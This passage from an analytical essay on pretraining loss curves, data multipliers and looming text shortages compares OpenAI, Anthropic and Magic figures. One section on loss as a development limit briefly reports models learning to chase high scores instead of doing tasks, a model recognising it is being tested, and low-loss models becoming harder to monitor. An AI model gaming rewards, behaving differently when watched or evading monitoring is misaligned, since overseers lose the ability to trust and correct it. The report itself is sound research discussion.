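The losses of future models could test this account. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15 nats, or 0.04 nats a year. The rate should eventually drop back toward that average if 2026 was mostly a delayed catch-up, but the faster rate could last if research itself has sped up.

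The published data do not separate token efficiency from the effects of computation and better training text. OpenAI's chart gives losses and dates but no model sizes, token counts or training FLOP. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against FLOP.

A data multiplier would also be largely guesswork without knowing what loss a perfect predictor would have on this code. If that loss is 0.50, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 reduces the avoidable loss from 0.404 to 0.261. If all the avoidable loss were in the Chinchilla data term, with β = 0.28, this reduction would be equivalent to training on about 5 times as many tokens. If a perfect predictor had a loss of 0.65, the same fall would be equivalent to 19 times as many. Neither figure would measure token efficiency, because a larger model or more text could have produced the same fall.

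### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI in December by publishing Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 scaling-law analysis that preceded Chinchilla. 机器之心 lists these losses and capability scores:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
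| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
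| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units to measure loss, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, not the values (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, but mostly among the internal models. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by 0.018 a year. Between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5.2 in the autumn, it fell by 0.013, or 0.02 to 0.03 a year, which is somewhat faster. Among the internal models, it fell by 0.013 between August and November, or about 0.05 a year. Adding internal models to the end of a curve of released models exaggerates the acceleration, because they appear on the chart earlier than a release with the same loss would. The August internal model, for example, nearly matches Fable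 5.2. Cotra and Denain avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of their fit.

Anthropic has revealed a little more than OpenAI about its training compute. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability and that, as a result, loss is a much better guide to capability than training FLOP.

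Better algorithms in this sense don't necessarily improve token efficiency. Anthropic also uses a lot of computation for experiments and for generating synthetic text, which the FLOP count of the final training run doesn't include. Anthropic has not published token counts, so some of the progress could come from training smaller models on more or better text.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

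GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the same two models. Much of the difference in capability comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's measurements also exclude written reasoning, which o3 uses to work through a problem before answering. According to Pachocki, such reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

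GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. By this rough estimate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point of o3's 22-point lead. GPT-4.5 also scored 12 points lower than o3 despite clearly better pretraining.

Anthropic's models show similar gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimals, but their scores differ by 10.5 points. Among the newest models, the August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

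Progress in capability and loss also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models released from 2023 onward on four measures. Progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, although OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat then. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on the fourth, which allows models five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, did not speed up.

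In 2026, the reverse happened. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but METR found no equally large acceleration in the capabilities index, according to 机器之心.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, suggests that reasoning training could explain a later acceleration at Anthropic as well. OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The second change might therefore be the same advance arriving later at another lab. But Anthropic's loss also fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026, so pretraining probably contributed too. The published figures can't divide the credit.

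Open models allow a more direct estimate, because anyone can measure their base models' loss. Ivanov examined open reasoning models in November 2026 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose base models had equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data. About half of the progress would therefore have continued even if loss had not fallen. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss forced developers to rely on other methods.

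### Loss as a limit on AI development

Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss levels that they won't go below until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan considers loss excellent for research and for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it alone as a limit. His first objection is that loss doesn't capture the capability models gain from reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

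Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or format the test text differently from the training text. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose little by having a higher one. Faking a low capability score would be harder, because it would require either a worse product or a false report that an auditor could detect.

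Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on weaker base models, which he considers riskier. A flaw in one of thousands of practice environments can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing the task properly. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with stronger pretraining showed misaligned behavior less often, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan treats this as only early evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

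Lower loss also raises a safety concern. OpenAI found that models with lower losses can do more tasks without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this concern but expects the models used for monitoring to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after full training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

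### Magic's tenfold gain

In September 2026, Magic reported that its pretraining was more than 10 times as compute-efficient as that of the leading open base models. It measured loss on held-out text in bits per byte, fitted a scaling law to its own runs, and used that law to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each open model's loss. The efficiency multiple is the open model's training compute divided by that estimate.

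The table compares two of Magic's runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 9.7×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

| Held-out text | Magic, 1.6×10^23 FLOP | Magic, 1.6×10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.202 | 48 |
| Solutions to math problems | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.678 | 127 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.404 | 45 |
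| Computer science papers | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.437 | 120 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.354 | 21 |

Magic's lead over newer models is smaller. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would reduce Magic's advantage on private code from 31-fold over K2 to about 12-fold over K3.

The multipliers come from tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and choice of text. For each change, Magic trained three models covering a hundredfold range of computation and kept the change if the fitted trend suggested it would help at scale. Magic published only the combined result. Thirty independent improvements of 8 percent each would give a tenfold gain, so no single change needs to be large. A switch from AdamW to Muon can't explain the lead over Kimi K2 or DeepSeek V4, since both already used Muon.

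The choice of text probably accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Magic wants its models to be good at coding and AI research, so it gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sports. Its multiplier over V4 Pro is 120 on computer science papers but only 21 on mathematics papers. A better optimizer alone would be unlikely to help one subject so much more than the other. In an experiment on public recipes and corpora, also from September 2026, changing the text produced a larger gain than changing the model, although the runs were far smaller.

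To make the tests fair, Magic used its own code and private code from other companies, and removed documents from its training data that closely matched the test text. It couldn't do the same for the open models' training data, so any overlap there would favor those models. On the other hand, Kimi K3 wrote the solutions to the math problems, so a recipe with more AI-written reasoning in its training text could have an advantage on that test.

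DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but this explains little of the difference. Under the original Chinchilla constants, counting only active parameters, a compute-optimal model would reach V4 Pro's predicted loss with about 20 percent less computation.

Magic's progress also looks more impressive because its starting point was weak. It estimates that its September recipe was 505 times as compute-efficient as its recipe from late 2024, but the older recipe was only a twenty-fourth as efficient as Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such multipliers can also depend on the size of the run. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company measures a threefold gain with its newest, larger model but only a 2.5-fold gain when it uses the same new methods at the previous year's scale.

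A short reinforcement learning test gives some evidence that Magic's lower losses bring greater capability. After reinforcement learning, the model from the larger run solved 72 percent of 400 private competition problems, while the model from the smaller run solved 31 percent. However, Magic scaled the reinforcement learning budget with each model's pretraining computation, so the larger model also received more of this training, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of lower loss.

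Comparisons with other companies' models also show that lower loss doesn't guarantee greater capability. The smaller Magic model had a lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro on solutions to math problems (0.647 against 0.678 bits per byte), but it solved only 31 percent of the competition problems, while V4 Pro solved 65 percent. Magic presumes that the other models received far more reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3 Ultra also had a lower loss than V4 Pro on these solutions but solved just 27 percent of the problems, which Magic thinks may be due to weaker training after pretraining.

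These figures don't show Magic's token efficiency. Magic lists the parameters and tokens of every open model but only the product 6ND for its own runs, and it doesn't explain why. Competition is a plausible reason, since Pachocki notes that even a list of losses gives rivals a clearer picture of a developer's position.

The smaller run's 1.58×10^23 FLOP could correspond to very different amounts of text:

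| Active parameters, if Magic used | Training tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 13 trillion | 2.5 |
| 5 billion | 5.3 trillion | 6 |
| 20 billion | 1.3 trillion | 25 |

All three are consistent with a compute multiplier of about 50. Even if the token count were known, the ratio would reflect both better methods and better text, and it wouldn't show how many of the tokens were distinct.

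## Can efficiency gains replace data volume?

If one recipe learns as much from a token as another learns from two, it can reach the same loss with half the text. If researchers keep making recipes more efficient, a shortage of text need not slow progress. This argument rests on five premises:

1. A data multiplier lowers the loss exactly as more tokens would.
2. The multiplier stays the same in much larger training runs.
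3. Gains from optimizers, regularization and ensembles multiply.
4. Researchers keep finding new gains.
5. The available text already contains what the model needs to learn.

The first premise is true almost by definition. The fourth and fifth are the weakest, because demand for text grows every year and no training recipe can teach a model a fact that is neither in its training text nor implied by it.

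### What a data multiplier changes

In the scaling law of Volkova and colleagues, doubling the data multiplier has the same effect as doubling the amount of text. With β = 0.28, either change reduces the data term by about 18 percent and leaves the model-size term and the irreducible loss unchanged.

For Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.94 nats, of which the data term is 0.163. Doubling the multiplier would lower the loss to 1.91, and a tenfold multiplier would lower it to 1.86. Even an unlimited multiplier could not bring the loss below 1.77 without a larger model.

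The same doubling lowers the loss less when there is more text. With the same constants, the reduction is 0.029 nats at 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.012 at 33 trillion and 0.006 at 300 trillion. The benefit of extra tokens shrinks in the same way, so this doesn't count against the first premise.

A more serious doubt is whether models with equal loss have equal abilities. Mandal and colleagues checked this for the ensembles they trained on 100 million tokens. They estimated how many tokens the nanochat reference recipe would need to match each ensemble, first on held-out loss and then on the benchmarks ARC-Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physics) and SciQ (science exam questions).

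| Data multiplier measured by | Eight independent models | q0, 256 epochs | q0, 960 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| PIQA | 8.0 | 17.0 | 14.7 |
| SciQ | 13.4 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| Average accuracy | 12.2 | 14.2 | 16.0 |

The multipliers for average accuracy are slightly higher than those for loss, so the savings carried over to these tasks. The differences between benchmarks mean little. On PIQA, the multiplier rose from 8.0 to 14.7 when accuracy rose from 67.0 to 67.7 percent, a change smaller than the standard error of at least one percentage point.

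### Whether multipliers last at larger scale

Most measurements of optimizer gains come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and they conflict on whether the gains shrink as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared two older optimizers, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent, on transformers of about 2 to 29 million parameters. AdamW was 1.67 times as compute-efficient in a test on a small model. The loss fell with nearly the same exponent for both optimizers, which is some further evidence that the gain stays constant as models grow. However, these models are too small for the result to be strong evidence about Muon in a large model.

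For regularization and ensembles, Kim and colleagues fitted L = E + A/D^α to each recipe's best losses, where D is the number of distinct tokens. If two recipes have the same E and α, the multiplier is the same at every D:

M = (A_ref/A_new)^(1/α)

Kim and colleagues predict that the savings will last as corpora grow, because the fitted exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24 and the fitted floors between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. These values are not close enough to each other to establish this for large corpora. With a floor of 1.93 nats and an exponent of 0.235, the standard recipe's loss is 1.82 nats above the floor at 200 million tokens, but only 0.11 nats above it at 33 trillion. At 33 trillion tokens, a fivefold gain in data efficiency would lower the loss by about 0.035 nats, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest fitted floors.

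Strong weight decay and ensembles have also helped models that are large relative to their text. Kim and colleagues' largest model had one distinct token for every seven parameters, while DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on about 680 tokens per active parameter. A text shortage would bring large models closer to the conditions of the small experiments, which could make these methods more useful. Suppose computation grows fourfold a year, text grows 3 percent, and developers spend the extra computation on parameters instead of epochs. Tokens per parameter would then fall by a factor of 3.8 each year, from 680 to 20 in less than three years and to one-seventh in a little over six.

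### Whether separate gains multiply

Two independent gains with multipliers of 2 combine to a multiplier of 4. At β = 0.28, each alone removes 17.6 percent of the data term, and together they remove 32.2 percent, slightly less than the sum. Researchers can therefore test independence by comparing the sum of the separate loss reductions with the reduction from the complete recipe.

The clearest evidence that gains overlap is about compute efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the effects of several improvements by removing them one at a time from a 3.6-million-parameter transformer. Four of these (the activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule) should together have produced a 3.55-fold gain. The measured gain was only 1.33-fold based on fitted scaling curves, or 2.7-fold based on individual training runs. Including the switch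 from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers raised the predicted gain to 21.7-fold and the measured gain to 7.9-fold based on scaling curves, or 5.9-fold based on individual runs.

The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may run worse than it did in the original car, because the other parts don't fit it. An engineer who tested each modern part by replacing it with its older version would overestimate how much each one contributed.

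Other experiments found combined gains at least as large as the sum of the separate ones. Grigorev made four changes to the architecture of a 70-million-parameter model. Separately, they lowered the training loss by 0.020, 0.013, 0.012 and 0.002, a total of 0.047. Together, they lowered it by 0.053. The extra 0.006 is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that the gains overlap.

*Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) found a larger effect in image classifiers. On a dataset with 100 image categories, AdamW's accuracy changed only modestly among the stronger training recipes, while Muon's rose by 13 percentage points. The largest part of Muon's gain came from blending training images and softening their labels, which are forms of regularization. Combining an optimizer with a regularizer can therefore improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, at least for images.

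For language models on a fixed text, some gains overlap for identifiable reasons:

- **Faster optimizers and repetition.** Another pass over the text can make up for part of AdamW's slower learning.
- **Weight decay and ensembles.** Members of a large ensemble do best with weaker weight decay than a single model, so the ensemble gives up some of the benefit of regularization.
- **Distillation and ensembles.** In q0, teaching each model to match the previous one makes their errors more alike, which weakens the ensemble, although the individual models improve by more than enough to compensate.

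The 5.17-fold saving reported by Kim and colleagues and the 12.9-fold saving reported by Mandal and colleagues come from complete recipes, so both already include these overlaps. Multiplying either figure by another 1.4 or 2 for Muon would need a separate test, and would be wrong for q0, which already uses Muon.

Tuning the existing optimizer can produce some of the gains credited to a new one. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a version of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both, the new version appeared 1.52 times as compute-efficient as ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each, the ratio fell to 1.03. Most of the apparent gain had come from using a weight decay that was too strong for ordinary Muon.

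The part that remained after tuning grew with model size, from 0.0036 bits per byte at 1.9 million active parameters to 0.0051 at 15 million. But the two larger sizes had only one run per setting, and some of the best settings were outside the range Xin tested.

Measuring whether two gains interact is harder than measuring either one. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test of whether removing part of the attention mechanism changed the benefit of a data treatment. The two models used the same random seed, but 53 of their 140 shared weight tensors started with different values because the program drew random numbers in a different order for each model. Copying the starting weights from one model to the other changed the estimated interaction from −0.69 to +0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero.

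### How fast efficiency would have to improve

Q Labs and Kim and colleagues both expect the supply of text to limit current training methods, because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. In its March 2026 announcement, Q Labs wrote that "intelligence will eventually be bottlenecked by data, not compute". Both groups see making better use of a fixed amount of text as the way around this limit.

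How much better depends on the two growth rates. If computation grows fourfold a year and the best number of tokens grows as its square root, the demand for tokens doubles. Text grows by a factor of 1.03. The data multiplier must make up the difference:

2/1.03 = 1.94 per year

A one-time efficiency gain of a factor of M therefore covers ln M/ln 1.94 years of growth. A twofold gain lasts about one year, a 5.17-fold gain about two and a half years, and a tenfold gain about three and a half. The smaller estimates for Muon, 1.4 and 1.1, cover about six months and seven weeks respectively.

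The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Multiplier growth needed per year | A gain of 2 lasts | A gain of 5.17 lasts | A gain of 10 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 1.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Computation grows fivefold | 2.17 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Computation grows twofold | 1.37 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Text does not grow | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
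| Text grows 10 percent | 1.82 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Demand for tokens grows 2.4-fold, as in the past | 2.33 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The growth of computation matters most. Villalobos and colleagues expect limits on electricity, chips and money to eventually slow it, and their compute-based projection of dataset sizes begins to flatten around 2030. The growth rate of text has little effect, because even 10 percent a year is small compared with a doubling of demand.

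The calculation starts when a developer has used all the available text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, nine times the 33 trillion used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would last another 3.3 years, with a range of 1.7 to 5.1 years for their low and high estimates of 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Closed developers may already use more text than DeepSeek, which would leave them less time.

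Adding the reserve to the efficiency gains risks double-counting the benefit of repeating text. The effective stock already includes that benefit, and so does Q Labs' tenfold gain, because its reference curve doesn't reflect the many epochs in Q Labs' recipe. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because their reference recipe also repeats text.

The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains require no extra computation. This is nearly true of a token-efficient optimizer, but not of ensembles. The student model that Kim and colleagues distilled from eight teachers took about 27 times as much computation as the best single model of its size. If computation grows fourfold each year, an increase that large takes 2.4 years, and a developer could have used the added computation to train a larger model instead.

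If the multiplier grows less than 1.94-fold a year, progress slows but doesn't stop. For instance, if the multiplier grew 1.4-fold a year, the effective amount of text would grow 1.44-fold a year instead of doubling.

### Whether new gains will keep arriving

Villalobos and colleagues raise the possibility that efficiency has been improving fast enough to compensate for a shortage of text. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, but they don't know how much of this comes from learning more per token. To offset the shortage, data efficiency would have to grow 1.94-fold a year, or 0.29 orders of magnitude, which is about 72 percent of the estimated progress. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and at the lower end progress would be too slow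 even if all of it were in data efficiency.

Past progress also came mostly from a few large changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352-fold, and the switch from Kaplan's scaling rules to Chinchilla's for 3.7-fold. The other changes in the total, such as better normalization and mixtures of experts, together contribute 2.6-fold. The paper extrapolates these totals from small models, and changing the gap between two exponents by 25 percent moves the overall gain to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold.

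Chinchilla's rules require more text, so they can't help a developer who has run out. Even if the 2.6-fold contribution from the smaller changes had been entirely a data multiplier, it would cover only about a year and a half of growth in demand. Another change as large as the transformer could cover many years, but we can't predict from the history when one will come.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The same paper describes a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, because transformers gain more from scale, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A developer short of data needs gains over the recipe already in use, so a fast historical trend measured against LSTMs offers little reassurance.

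Current training recipes still seem far from any fundamental limit on sample efficiency. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists the sample inefficiency of neural networks among the field's puzzles, since people appear to learn from several orders of magnitude less data. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because people also learn through their senses and by acting, inherit a brain shaped by evolution, and remember far fewer facts than a language model does.

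The best data multiplier in the NanoGPT Slowrun more than tripled in four months, much faster than 1.94-fold a year, but contestants were combining known methods and using far more computation. Returns also diminished. In the last step, nearly quadrupling q0's epochs added less than 10 percent to the multiplier.

AI systems could speed up the search for better training recipes. The coding agents in Prime Intellect's trial were better at tuning and combining known methods than at finding new ones, but more capable models have appeared since. Faster research may explain part of the 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, although the published figures don't show how much.

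Efficiency has historically improved 2.1-fold a year. If AI doubled that pace on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would improve 4.4-fold a year, and less than half of that progress would need to be in data efficiency to keep up with demand. This assumes that AI is equally good at finding every kind of improvement.

It might not, for two reasons. First, an agent can test thousands of ideas with little computation only if the models are small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that some changes look modest at small scale and become important only in large runs, so the computation available for experiments also limits discovery. Second, small tests can mislead if an agent doesn't retune each method, a mistake that the agents in Prime Intellect's trial often made.

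More careful testing is affordable at small scale. Xin did all 81 of the study's training runs on a single T4, an inexpensive GPU. But when Xin used the two smaller model sizes to predict the best settings for the largest, the predicted settings raised the loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, compared with a real gain of 0.0051. An automated search would need to retune at several sizes before its small gains could be trusted.

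### Skills and facts

A model can learn a skill from examples and apply it to new cases, so it can learn addition without seeing the answer to every problem. With a better training recipe, a model can learn the general rule sooner and so learn more of a skill from the same text.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment with mathematical text, most of the ensemble's lead over the model trained on the full collection was on GSM8K, where it scored 53.0 percent against 49.5. The lead was at most half a point on the two other mathematics benchmarks. The models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so the 4 billion tokens of mathematical text may have mainly strengthened skills they already had.

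Efficiency gains can't supply facts that are missing from the data. If a company never published the result of an experiment, a model can't learn it from the web, however efficient its training. Suppose a text names twelve companies that ran a trial but gives no hint about which one succeeded. The best possible prediction assigns each a probability of 1/12, for a loss of ln 12, or about 2.5 nats, on the name. An additional document might reduce that loss, but a higher data multiplier can't.

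Efficiency can still help with facts that the text mentions only rarely. In a simple example based on Zipf's law, the most common fact appears 1 million times, the second 500,000 times, and the r-th 1,000,000/r times. With a training recipe that needs ten mentions per fact, a language model learns the 100,000 most common facts. Doubling the text doubles the mentions of each fact, so the model learns 200,000. A better recipe that needs only five mentions also yields 200,000 from the original text, so in this example halving the mentions needed has the same effect as doubling the data.

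Efficiency gains can replace additional text only until a model learns every fact from a single mention. In this example, the model would then learn 1 million facts, ten times as many as with the first recipe, and only more text could raise that number. The limit is less sharp in practice because real facts are not independent, and a good model can infer some that the text never states.

Data multipliers are based on held-out loss, which depends on both a model's skills and the facts it knows. A training recipe could reach a multiplier of 10 because the model predicts grammar and arguments much better, even if it learns few additional facts. This might be as good as ten times the text for a model that writes proofs, but it might not be for one that answers questions about local history or rare diseases.

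A developer can also supply missing facts by giving the model documents or a search tool when it answers a question, but only if someone has recorded those facts. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from observations and experiments to surpass human knowledge of the real world. They also suggest identifying valuable skills and the data needed to teach them, since a total token count can hide a shortage in one subject.

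### Synthetic text and reinforcement learning

Some researchers think the supply of human text matters less than the growth rates suggest, because models can produce their own training material. The volume is available. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day, which is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens. That is more than DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on.

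The value of generated text depends on how much new information it contains. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on model output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Mixing in human text or making the generated text more diverse reduces the problem. Generated data has worked best where a program can check the result. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from synthetic problems. The rules of the games and of geometry supplied information that no human had written down.

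Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of checking and can bring large gains without a lower pretraining loss, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. A developer with little new text can therefore still make progress in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning helps less in subjects where no program can recognize a correct answer, and it can't recover a fact that exists only in someone's private records.

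Private text could help with such facts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, and would seriously violate people's privacy.

Paying people to write would also be expensive. The same researchers estimate that 10 million people writing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers can afford new human text mainly in small amounts, such as worked solutions by experts. Token efficiency is especially valuable for such text because each token costs far more than one from the web.
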